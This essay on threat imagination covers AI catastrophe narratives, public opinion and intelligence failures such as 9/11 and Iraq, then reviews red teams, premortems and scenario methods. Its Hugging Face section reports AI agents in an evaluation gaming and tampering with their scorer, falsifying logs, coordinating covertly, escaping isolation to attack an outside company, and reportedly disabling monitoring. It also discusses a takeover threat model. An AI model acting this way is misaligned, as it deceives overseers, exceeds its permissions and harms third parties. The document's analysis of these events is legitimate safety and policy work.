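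In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that people worry too much about Skynet because it is a charismatic threat. They take the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who meant the quality that leads people to treat a leader as having exceptional powers, and extend it to dangers. In conservation, the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat. Skynet similarly attracts concern more easily than climate change does. Agar and Vilaça add the psychologist Elke Weber's claim that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, fear of superintelligent machines uses up concern that could have gone to the climate or to the workers whom AI displaces.

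They also distinguish between worrying more because of new evidence and worrying more because of a good film. A traveller who has just watched a thriller about kidnapped tourists might pay for insurance that includes rescue by mercenaries, even when visiting a country with no history of terrorism.

This is a believable account of how fear of AI could become excessive, and it fits the experiments in which people gave rare dangers too much weight after reading about them. But to say that people worry too much, one needs some view of how much worry AI deserves, and Agar and Vilaça say they offer none. The traveller's case is also easier to judge, because a long record without terrorism is some evidence that a country is safe, whereas superintelligent AI has no record.

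Films may also make the danger easier to laugh off, for example if a minister hears "AI takeover" and thinks of Arnold Schwarzenegger. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power, which companies then got by ordinary means. Calling the idea magic let people reject a forecast because of how it sounded, much as Schelling's planners confused the unfamiliar with the improbable. This anecdote doesn't show how common the reaction is.

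In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, an essay for the British magazine Prospect, Mudd suggests that people have barely imagined an AI catastrophe. She draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher who argued after Hiroshima that humans could now produce things whose effects they could not imagine, a mismatch he called the "Promethean gap". People associate nuclear war with the mushroom cloud and pandemics with hospitals and morgues, Mudd writes, but they hear about loss of control over AI in terms of probabilities and model behaviour. The people racing to build AI, meanwhile, picture their own future in detail, with cured diseases and settlements on other planets.

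Mudd can be right, and so can Agar and Vilaça, because the vivid danger in films differs from the one most researchers describe. People who look for killer robots in a researcher's scenario and find only software that nobody can supervise may think the danger less likely, just as students thought an invented disease less likely when its symptoms were hard to picture. Films also draw attention away from dangers that would be dull to watch, such as a company gradually handing its work to AI systems until its staff can no longer check it.

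Some scholars have borrowed the films' assumptions too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many defined AI by comparing it with humans or assumed that it would become conscious. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their criticism is fair but applies to only part of the debate. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and acknowledge that most writing on the subject appears outside peer-reviewed journals. The worry about AI agents that evade their controls also doesn't depend on AI becoming conscious.

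### What people say they believe

American pollsters hardly asked about terrorism in the months before September 2001, but they often ask about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. In a YouGov poll the same year, roughly four in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

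Neither result shows that people expect a catastrophe. Pew's question covers everything from lost jobs to fake videos, and people can tell YouGov they are somewhat concerned about the end of the human race without thinking it likely. Asking the public for a probability is no more reliable, because the answers depend heavily on the form of the question. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also thought a serious AI disaster less likely than experts did.

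The public may expect less of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. People outside the industry seem to judge AI more by what it does now. The staff know more, but they have a financial interest in believing that their products will keep improving.

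Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether fear of an AI catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms (such as discrimination and misinformation), or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

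This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because legislatures have limited time in session and newspapers have limited space on the front page. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false.

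Bareis and colleagues believe that speculation about extinction has hindered efforts to regulate present harms. Their examples show that it has influenced politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023. But the examples don't show that a rule on present harms failed as a result, and the EU has legislated on both kinds of risk. Its AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and since 2 December 2026 it has also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. But the amendment that added the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

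Belief in a catastrophe may also do little to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public pressure. They think people avoid the subject of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the warnings relate to them personally. They found that people became more concerned about AI when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, a politician who wants public support for controls on AI might do better to talk about jobs than extinction.

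### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the public had a real incident involving AI agents to consider. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these were unintentionally impossible because no one could exploit the flaw.

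The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents joined in and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

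Within about four hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read the log of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they started large joint projects to fool or tamper with the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. From 11 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat.

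The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own logs. In about 7% of the logs the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. These attempts were small tests and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a shorter summary, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But a person reviewing the logs would have seen the same false entries as the scorer.

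OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. The logs were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents often made mistakes. METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for using AI models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. An agent left the first known note for others on 12 May, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet. A team at the company noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared system, but the leaders who handled the problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Engineers rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs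 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. One part of the organisation knew something that another part needed, as when the CIA did not tell the FBI about Khalid al-Mihdhar's visa.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI wrote that a security alert on 19 July led its staff to connect the attack to their own agents the next day. California's attorney general alleges that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

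### Had anyone described it?

Smaller incidents of this kind had happened before, though none had been seen on this scale. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model, during another hacking test, had found that the computer it was meant to attack was not running. The model used a misconfigured part of the test system to start a modified copy of that computer and read the flag from it. It too had faced a task that was impossible within the intended limits, and had gone outside them to complete it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

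Safety researchers had also warned about such incidents for years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes an AI that could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped from its developer. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards they require, already had a "critical" level for cyberattacks. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts thought the break-in showed that OpenAI's models had reached that level. But the level describes what a model can do, and much of the danger in July came from a thousand agents pooling their work.

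Even specialists had not pictured this. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong at the start of the investigation. She expected a handful of separate escapes and found 1,200 agents in organised teams. She had assumed that reports of agents "leaving notes" were a garbled reference to something routine. She thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. She was also surprised by how readily they made sacrifices for one another and that they tried to alter their logs. Atmospheric chemists had similarly foreseen ozone loss but not the Antarctic ozone hole.

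California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, depends on this difference between a general hazard and a particular event. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI had called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July. Both descriptions can be accurate. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the message board, just as Judge Hellerstein's 2003 ruling did not require airlines to have foreseen an attack on the Twin Towers.

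*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the state is singling it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the laboratories had identified it before July, this reply would help the state argue that the hack was foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If enough of those cases were serious and came before July, the word "unprecedented" would be harder to defend. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

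The attorney general also calls talk of "rogue" AI "science fiction fantasies". This is shrewd in a complaint, because a judge can hold a careless company responsible without taking a view on superintelligence. It also shows how readily officials dismiss the larger danger as fiction, even while describing hundreds of agents that had escaped their developer's control.

### How close was it to a catastrophe?

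Cotra thinks the break-in was a big step towards the worst case. Six months earlier, in a typical known case of cheating, one agent edited a test to make it pass. Compared with that, she writes, July felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months the most capable agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then draw newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents might come to control its future models, and by then governments and armies might depend on those models.

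Readers of Cotra's essay raised good objections. One listed ways AI might seize power, from engineered germs to a robot uprising, and doubted that most were possible within six months. A reply pointed out that Cotra seemed to expect only the hidden operation by then, and a takeover later, if at all. Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on isolated computers. Someone else suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task, and that communication and concealment happened to help.

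That last explanation may well be correct, but it isn't very reassuring. Many researchers fear that an AI will do harm as a means to an ordinary goal, and in July the agents did harm to get a passing grade. The 50% figure is the weaker part of Cotra's argument, because nobody knows what else a takeover would require. The agents set a precedent by evading isolation, cooperating without permission and attacking a company that had nothing to do with their task. No agents are known to have kept a hidden goal for months, survived a determined attempt to shut them down or gained control of anything that could kill large numbers of people. OpenAI began stopping the tests when it noticed what was happening.

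OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra fears it may be the last clear one. These agents mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer, and she thinks they could easily have hidden more from people if they had been trying to.

### A story told by the industry?

The break-in seems to have changed opinion first among people who already followed AI closely. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new and that the interesting question is why it shifted the mood in policy circles when other incidents had not. Alarm spread to the wider public in September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior employee could cause such a stir with claims that others had made for years.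 But something similar happened in the millennium alert of 1999, when one arrest did more to raise the alarm than many reports had.

Ball has made the best-known case that people imagine AI doom too much. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has imposed this story on everyone else. Ball writes that technology companies have exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and promoted a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, so journalists treat their employees' fears as expert evidence. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) adds that the alarm may hide problems such as fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images. It can also work as advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Ball doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he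 accepts that Coxon was sincerely worried.

He is right that many interviewers have been too easily impressed. Hardly anyone asked the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, for example, how he arrived at his estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction. No one, including people who work at AI companies, has a reliable method for making such estimates, whether high or low.

Ball's most useful argument is that reports that the AI had "gone rogue" made OpenAI sound like a bystander. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the company had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the models a route to the internet. California's attorney general makes nearly the same complaint. Ball also objects that METR's investigation uses words like "workstreams" and "coordinators", which describe software as a team of colleagues,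 and covers little of the company's own conduct. This is partly because OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside the investigation's scope.

The claim that the industry imposed the story fits the history less well. Čapek was writing a century ago. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want the companies to stop. Ball mentions all four. The industry may well have amplified the story and profited from it, but it did not invent it. A warning can also be true even if the industry benefits from it.

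Ball also reports Mitchell's point that the AI was never out of control, because staff could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". They were not, and the agents had been using the new message board for 11 days before OpenAI's alert on 19 July. Being able to switch an AI off helps only if someone knows when to do it. More worryingly, Boone reports that the attorney general also alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

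### Words and laws in 2026

Leaders issued many warnings after the break-in. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed laws that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

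In the same month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that runaway improvement could threaten human survival. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants international principles to come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

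Fewer measures are binding. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

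The federal government has shown that it can act without a new law. In June 2026, before the break-in, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. But companies can't easily plan for the system because officials have published little about how it works.

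California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law in 2025. SB 53 was already in force when the Hugging Face attack happened, but KQED reported that it did not cover the attack. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The legislators had imagined the disaster but left out one of its likely early signs, much as the Counterterrorist Center never listed flight training as an indicator.

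California had considered a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and made developers liable for harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues criticise the bill as alarmist because it was meant to prevent disasters from models "not yet known to exist". Any law passed before an unprecedented danger appears has to deal with things not yet known to exist, although it is more likely than a later law to put the burden in the wrong place.

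The EU has gone further than anyone else on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month. The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the kind of internal testing that led to the break-in. If they are right, this law too does not cover the activity that caused the first serious incident.

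The break-in did lead to some practical changes. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs, and began to build more isolated test environments and expand its monitoring. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that 15 states were jointly demanding answers from the company. Like California's suit under general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, these steps address a company's carelessness with a dangerous product and don't require anyone to believe that an AI takeover could happen.

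Governments that fully believed in the danger might still do little, because restrictions are expensive and a rival country could pull ahead. Inaction therefore doesn't prove disbelief, although the 9/11 Commission inferred disbelief from how little two presidents did. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Congress took 14 months after 9/11 to pass the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. Less than five months have passed since the break-in, so the lack of a federal law on AI is weak evidence of disbelief.

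Governments may not have that much time with AI. Cotra expects agents to be able to carry out a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until mid-2028.

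## Can organisations learn to imagine new threats without chasing false ones?

Acting early on a frightening scenario can also go badly wrong. In March 2003, eighteen months after the 9/11 attacks, the United States invaded Iraq, largely on the belief that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding a nuclear programme. Inspectors later found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. *Intelligence failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) discusses 9/11 and Iraq together. Each led to an official commission, the first because the agencies had underrated a threat and the second because they had overrated one.

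### The opposite error in Iraq

American analysts in 2002 could easily picture an Iraqi bomb. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered a nuclear programme much larger than the agencies had suspected. Analysts were reluctant to repeat that mistake. When Iraq bought aluminium tubes, most analysts concluded that it wanted to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies had been so sure Iraq had weapons that they never assigned a red team to challenge that belief.

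McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, considers Iraq a worse intelligence failure than 9/11. He argues that the error about Iraq's weapons permitted the invasion, and that low estimates of the war's cost kept Congress from debating it properly. He may overstate the influence of the intelligence, since President Bush might have invaded anyway. But he is right that a false alarm can do as much harm as a missed threat. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

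Officials may be prone to this kind of error. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners how likely it was that various statements about world affairs were true. When they said 90%, the statement was true less than 60% of the time. They also leaned towards believing whichever claim they were asked about. In some groups, a random half were asked how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, for example, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions of a question should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110% on average, and exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

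In the fault-tree experiments, people barely noticed when branches were missing. Together, the two results suggest that officials will give too little weight to threats nobody has listed and too much to threats they are asked about. An organisation that simply adds threats to its list could go straight from neglecting threats to raising false alarms. The evidence is limited because Friedman collected quick answers, mostly about current facts, and did not test how officials judge dangers with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening.

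A little training helped. Some participants, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. Their average Brier score, which measures squared error, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Someone who answered 50% to every question, in effect admitting that they didn't know, would have scored 0.250, better than the average even for officials who had read the warning. Friedman also recommends weighing several explanations at once. In 2002 that would have meant estimating the chances that the tubes were for centrifuges, for rockets or for something else, with the estimates adding up to 100%.

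### When is a precaution worth its price?

No organisation can completely avoid both missed threats and false alarms, because whatever makes it quicker to believe warnings also makes it believe more false ones. The usual rule is to act when the probability of a loss multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of acting (*p* × *L* > *C*). If the precaution would prevent only part of the loss, *L* should be that part.

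Suppose an agency's analysts flag 100 scenarios. Two will happen unless somebody acts, but nobody knows which two, and each would do $10 billion of damage. If guarding against one scenario costs $100 million, the agency should guard against all 100. It will spend $10 billion to prevent $20 billion of damage, even though 98 of the precautions will be unnecessary. If each precaution costs $500 million, guarding against everything costs $50 billion, and the agency would do better to do nothing.

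The agency could do better still by investigating first. Suppose that a $10 million study of each scenario would rule out 88 of the 98 false ones and neither of the real ones. The studies would cost $1 billion and precautions against the remaining 12 scenarios would cost $6 billion, leaving a net gain of $13 billion. If the studies wrongly ruled out one of the real dangers, the net gain would shrink to $3.5 billion. Good checks are therefore worth a great deal when precautions are expensive, but an agency can tolerate a high rate of false alarms when precautions are cheap, as with sealing the doors at Fukushima.

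According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in deciding how to respond. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack justifies a lot of effort, but treating it as certain makes acting look 100 times as valuable as it is. Almost any expense or harm will then seem acceptable.

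In Iraq, the US government misjudged the cost as well as the probability. The White House budget director suggested in late 2002 that a war might cost $50 billion to $60 billion, and by 2011 Congress had provided about $800 billion. Friedman notes that senior officials had made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that the army could easily stabilise the country. They also had a cheap way to investigate further, because United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

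Fear makes the rule harder to follow. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the tendency to think about how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. Part of his evidence was a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the medians were $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. The payments were hypothetical, but a government that reacted the same way would spend almost as much on an unlikely horror as on a nearly certain one. Sunstein did not conclude that officials should ignore public fear, because fear itself does harm, for instance when people stop flying.

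The political scientist John Mueller believes that the United States greatly overspent on security after 9/11. In 2011 he and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the country was spending about $75 billion more a year on homeland security than before the attacks. They calculated that, to be worth the money, the extra spending would have to stop more than four attacks a day like the car bomb that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010. But they did not oppose every precaution. In an earlier study they had estimated that hardened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while air marshals cost about $180 million.

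Defenders of the spending can reply that the Times Square bomb was small, and that most of the expected loss may come from a far larger attack. If a nuclear explosion in a city would cost $5 trillion, then $75 billion a year is worth spending if it lowers the annual chance of one by 1.5 percentage points. That is still a demanding test, because the chance would have to be at least 1.5% a year to begin with, and much of the money went on measures such as airport screening, which would not stop a bomb in a lorry. Defenders can also say that attacks have been rare because of the spending. This is hard to check, as with the Year 2000 repairs, but the example of the cockpit doors suggests that Mueller and Stewart's method can at least separate good precautions from poor ones.

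### Red teams

A red team can guard against both errors by looking for attacks that officials have neglected or for flaws in beliefs they hold too firmly. George Tenet set up such a unit at the CIA, the Red Cell, within about a day of the 9/11 attacks. He wanted its small staff to write what other analysts were not writing and to make senior officials uncomfortable. WikiLeaks later published two of its memos, one of which asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Nearly all of its other work is secret, so outsiders can't tell how often it has been right or how many false alarms it has raised. It was already operating in the run-up to the Iraq war, when the intelligence agencies failed to challenge their main assumption.

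Managers can also ignore what a red team finds. Before 9/11 the FAA had its own, whose members tried to smuggle weapons past airport screeners. One of them, Bogdan Dzakovic, told the 9/11 Commission that they had succeeded up to 90% of the time and that the agency had done nothing about it. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers needed the fleet for the rest of the exercise, so they refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

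A red team got a quicker response in 2015, when government testers carried mock weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. When ABC News reported the result, the homeland security secretary immediately reassigned the acting head of the screening agency and ordered retraining. The publicity and the kind of evidence probably both mattered. Nobody could deny that the mock weapons had got through, whereas a memo about how foreigners might come to see America is easy to dismiss.

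Red teams are also limited by their members' imagination. Carpenter and colleagues point out that people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour can use only the prompts and test environments they think to create. Results can go out of date as well. In a 2024 RAND exercise, researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to an AI model made little difference to their plans. By early 2025 AI had matched expert virologists at laboratory troubleshooting, so the exercise was no guide to what newer models could do.

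### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem so that the people who made a plan could criticise it themselves. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. Because everyone is supposed to find faults, nobody has to worry about seeming disloyal.

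In *Performing a project premortem*, published in Harvard Business Review in 2007, Klein cited research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington to say that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, compared this claim with their 1989 study and found that the results did not fully support it. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could all be wrong.

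Later experiments have tested the method more directly. The most relevant to new threats is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes in detail. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave every team the same plan, to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. Experts who did not know which method each team had used rated the premortem teams' risks higher on a combined score for creativity and plausibility. Those teams also did better at spotting the serious surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. This is encouraging, though with only about 20 teams, a few unusually good ones could have affected the result. The plausibility scores are the closest any of these experiments came to checking for false alarms.

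Most of the other tests measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak, and a premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a response to a computer security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups did no better than individuals. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. People usually are too confident about plans, but a premortem might make an organisation that already worries too much worry more.

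Some evidence comes from outside the classroom. *Improving Planning*, a 2017 thesis, describes a trial in which teams drawn from 52 Army cadets used premortems in three of six timed field exercises and a standard military method in the other three. *Premortem light* reports an experiment of the same design, in which teams made better plans and fewer errors when they used a short premortem, and took no more time in total. EFCOG, a group of contractors who run facilities for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and found them much more effective at bringing out risks. The reviewers were judging a technique that their own industry had adopted, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

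The evidence that premortems lead people to act is weaker. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, but they also blamed their imagined failure more on luck, the weather and other things outside their control. They were no more likely than the others to do something to improve their results. The participants were working alone on personal goals, so teams with a manager might behave differently.

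Officials have another reason for caution. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and undermine support for a strategy, or that participants may use the exercise to weaken the strategy. So they held theirs quietly, among people they trusted, and kept no written record. This protects the people who speak up, but nobody can later check which of their fears came true.

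### Scenario exercises

In scenario exercises, people look beyond a particular plan to how the world might change. HSToday's *Have We Conquered the Failure of Imagination?* recommends several, including "Threatcasting", in which participants imagine what could go wrong over the next ten years and work backwards to find ways to prevent it. The article offers no evidence that these methods work. Its main example is Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which it describes as another failure of imagination. But the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's detailed plan more than a year earlier and that officials had judged it beyond the group's abilities.

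A well-designed exercise can lead to preparations. In July 2004 American officials spent a week working through "Hurricane Pam", a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. Louisiana officials credited the exercise with improving the evacuation by road, and most residents got out in time. But planners had not finished working out how to help people without cars, partly because money for follow-up meetings had run short. The exercise seems to have helped most where the remedy cost little and one authority could carry it out.

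Scenarios can also make people judge too many outcomes likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts on world politics work through detailed scenarios. They became more open to surprising outcomes, but they raised their probability estimates for so many of them that the totals came to well over 100%. The experts who were normally the better forecasters were the most affected, apparently because they could easily imagine how each story might come true.

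### Scenario writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* is an attempt to get the benefit of scenarios without this inflation. Carpenter and colleagues begin with people's tendency to assume that the worst thing that has ever happened is the worst that can happen, which the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem" after the Roman poet. TEPCO's engineers made this assumption when they took the 1960 Chilean tsunami as their worst case, and so did the insurers who based the price of terrorism cover on past losses.

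Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not yet happened, and those that nobody has thought of. In their model, an event can move from unimagined to imagined, then to observed, but never back, because the model assumes that nobody forgets. People who simply wait will eventually discover every danger by suffering it, but they can discover some sooner by writing scenarios. Real institutions do forget, and a better memory of the 869 tsunami would have helped TEPCO more than a new scenario.

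Under the proposed procedure, an agency writes one detailed scenario and sends it to a group of insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost. The underwriters also keep updating their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and starts on another. It should continue for as long as the next round is likely to be worth more than it costs.

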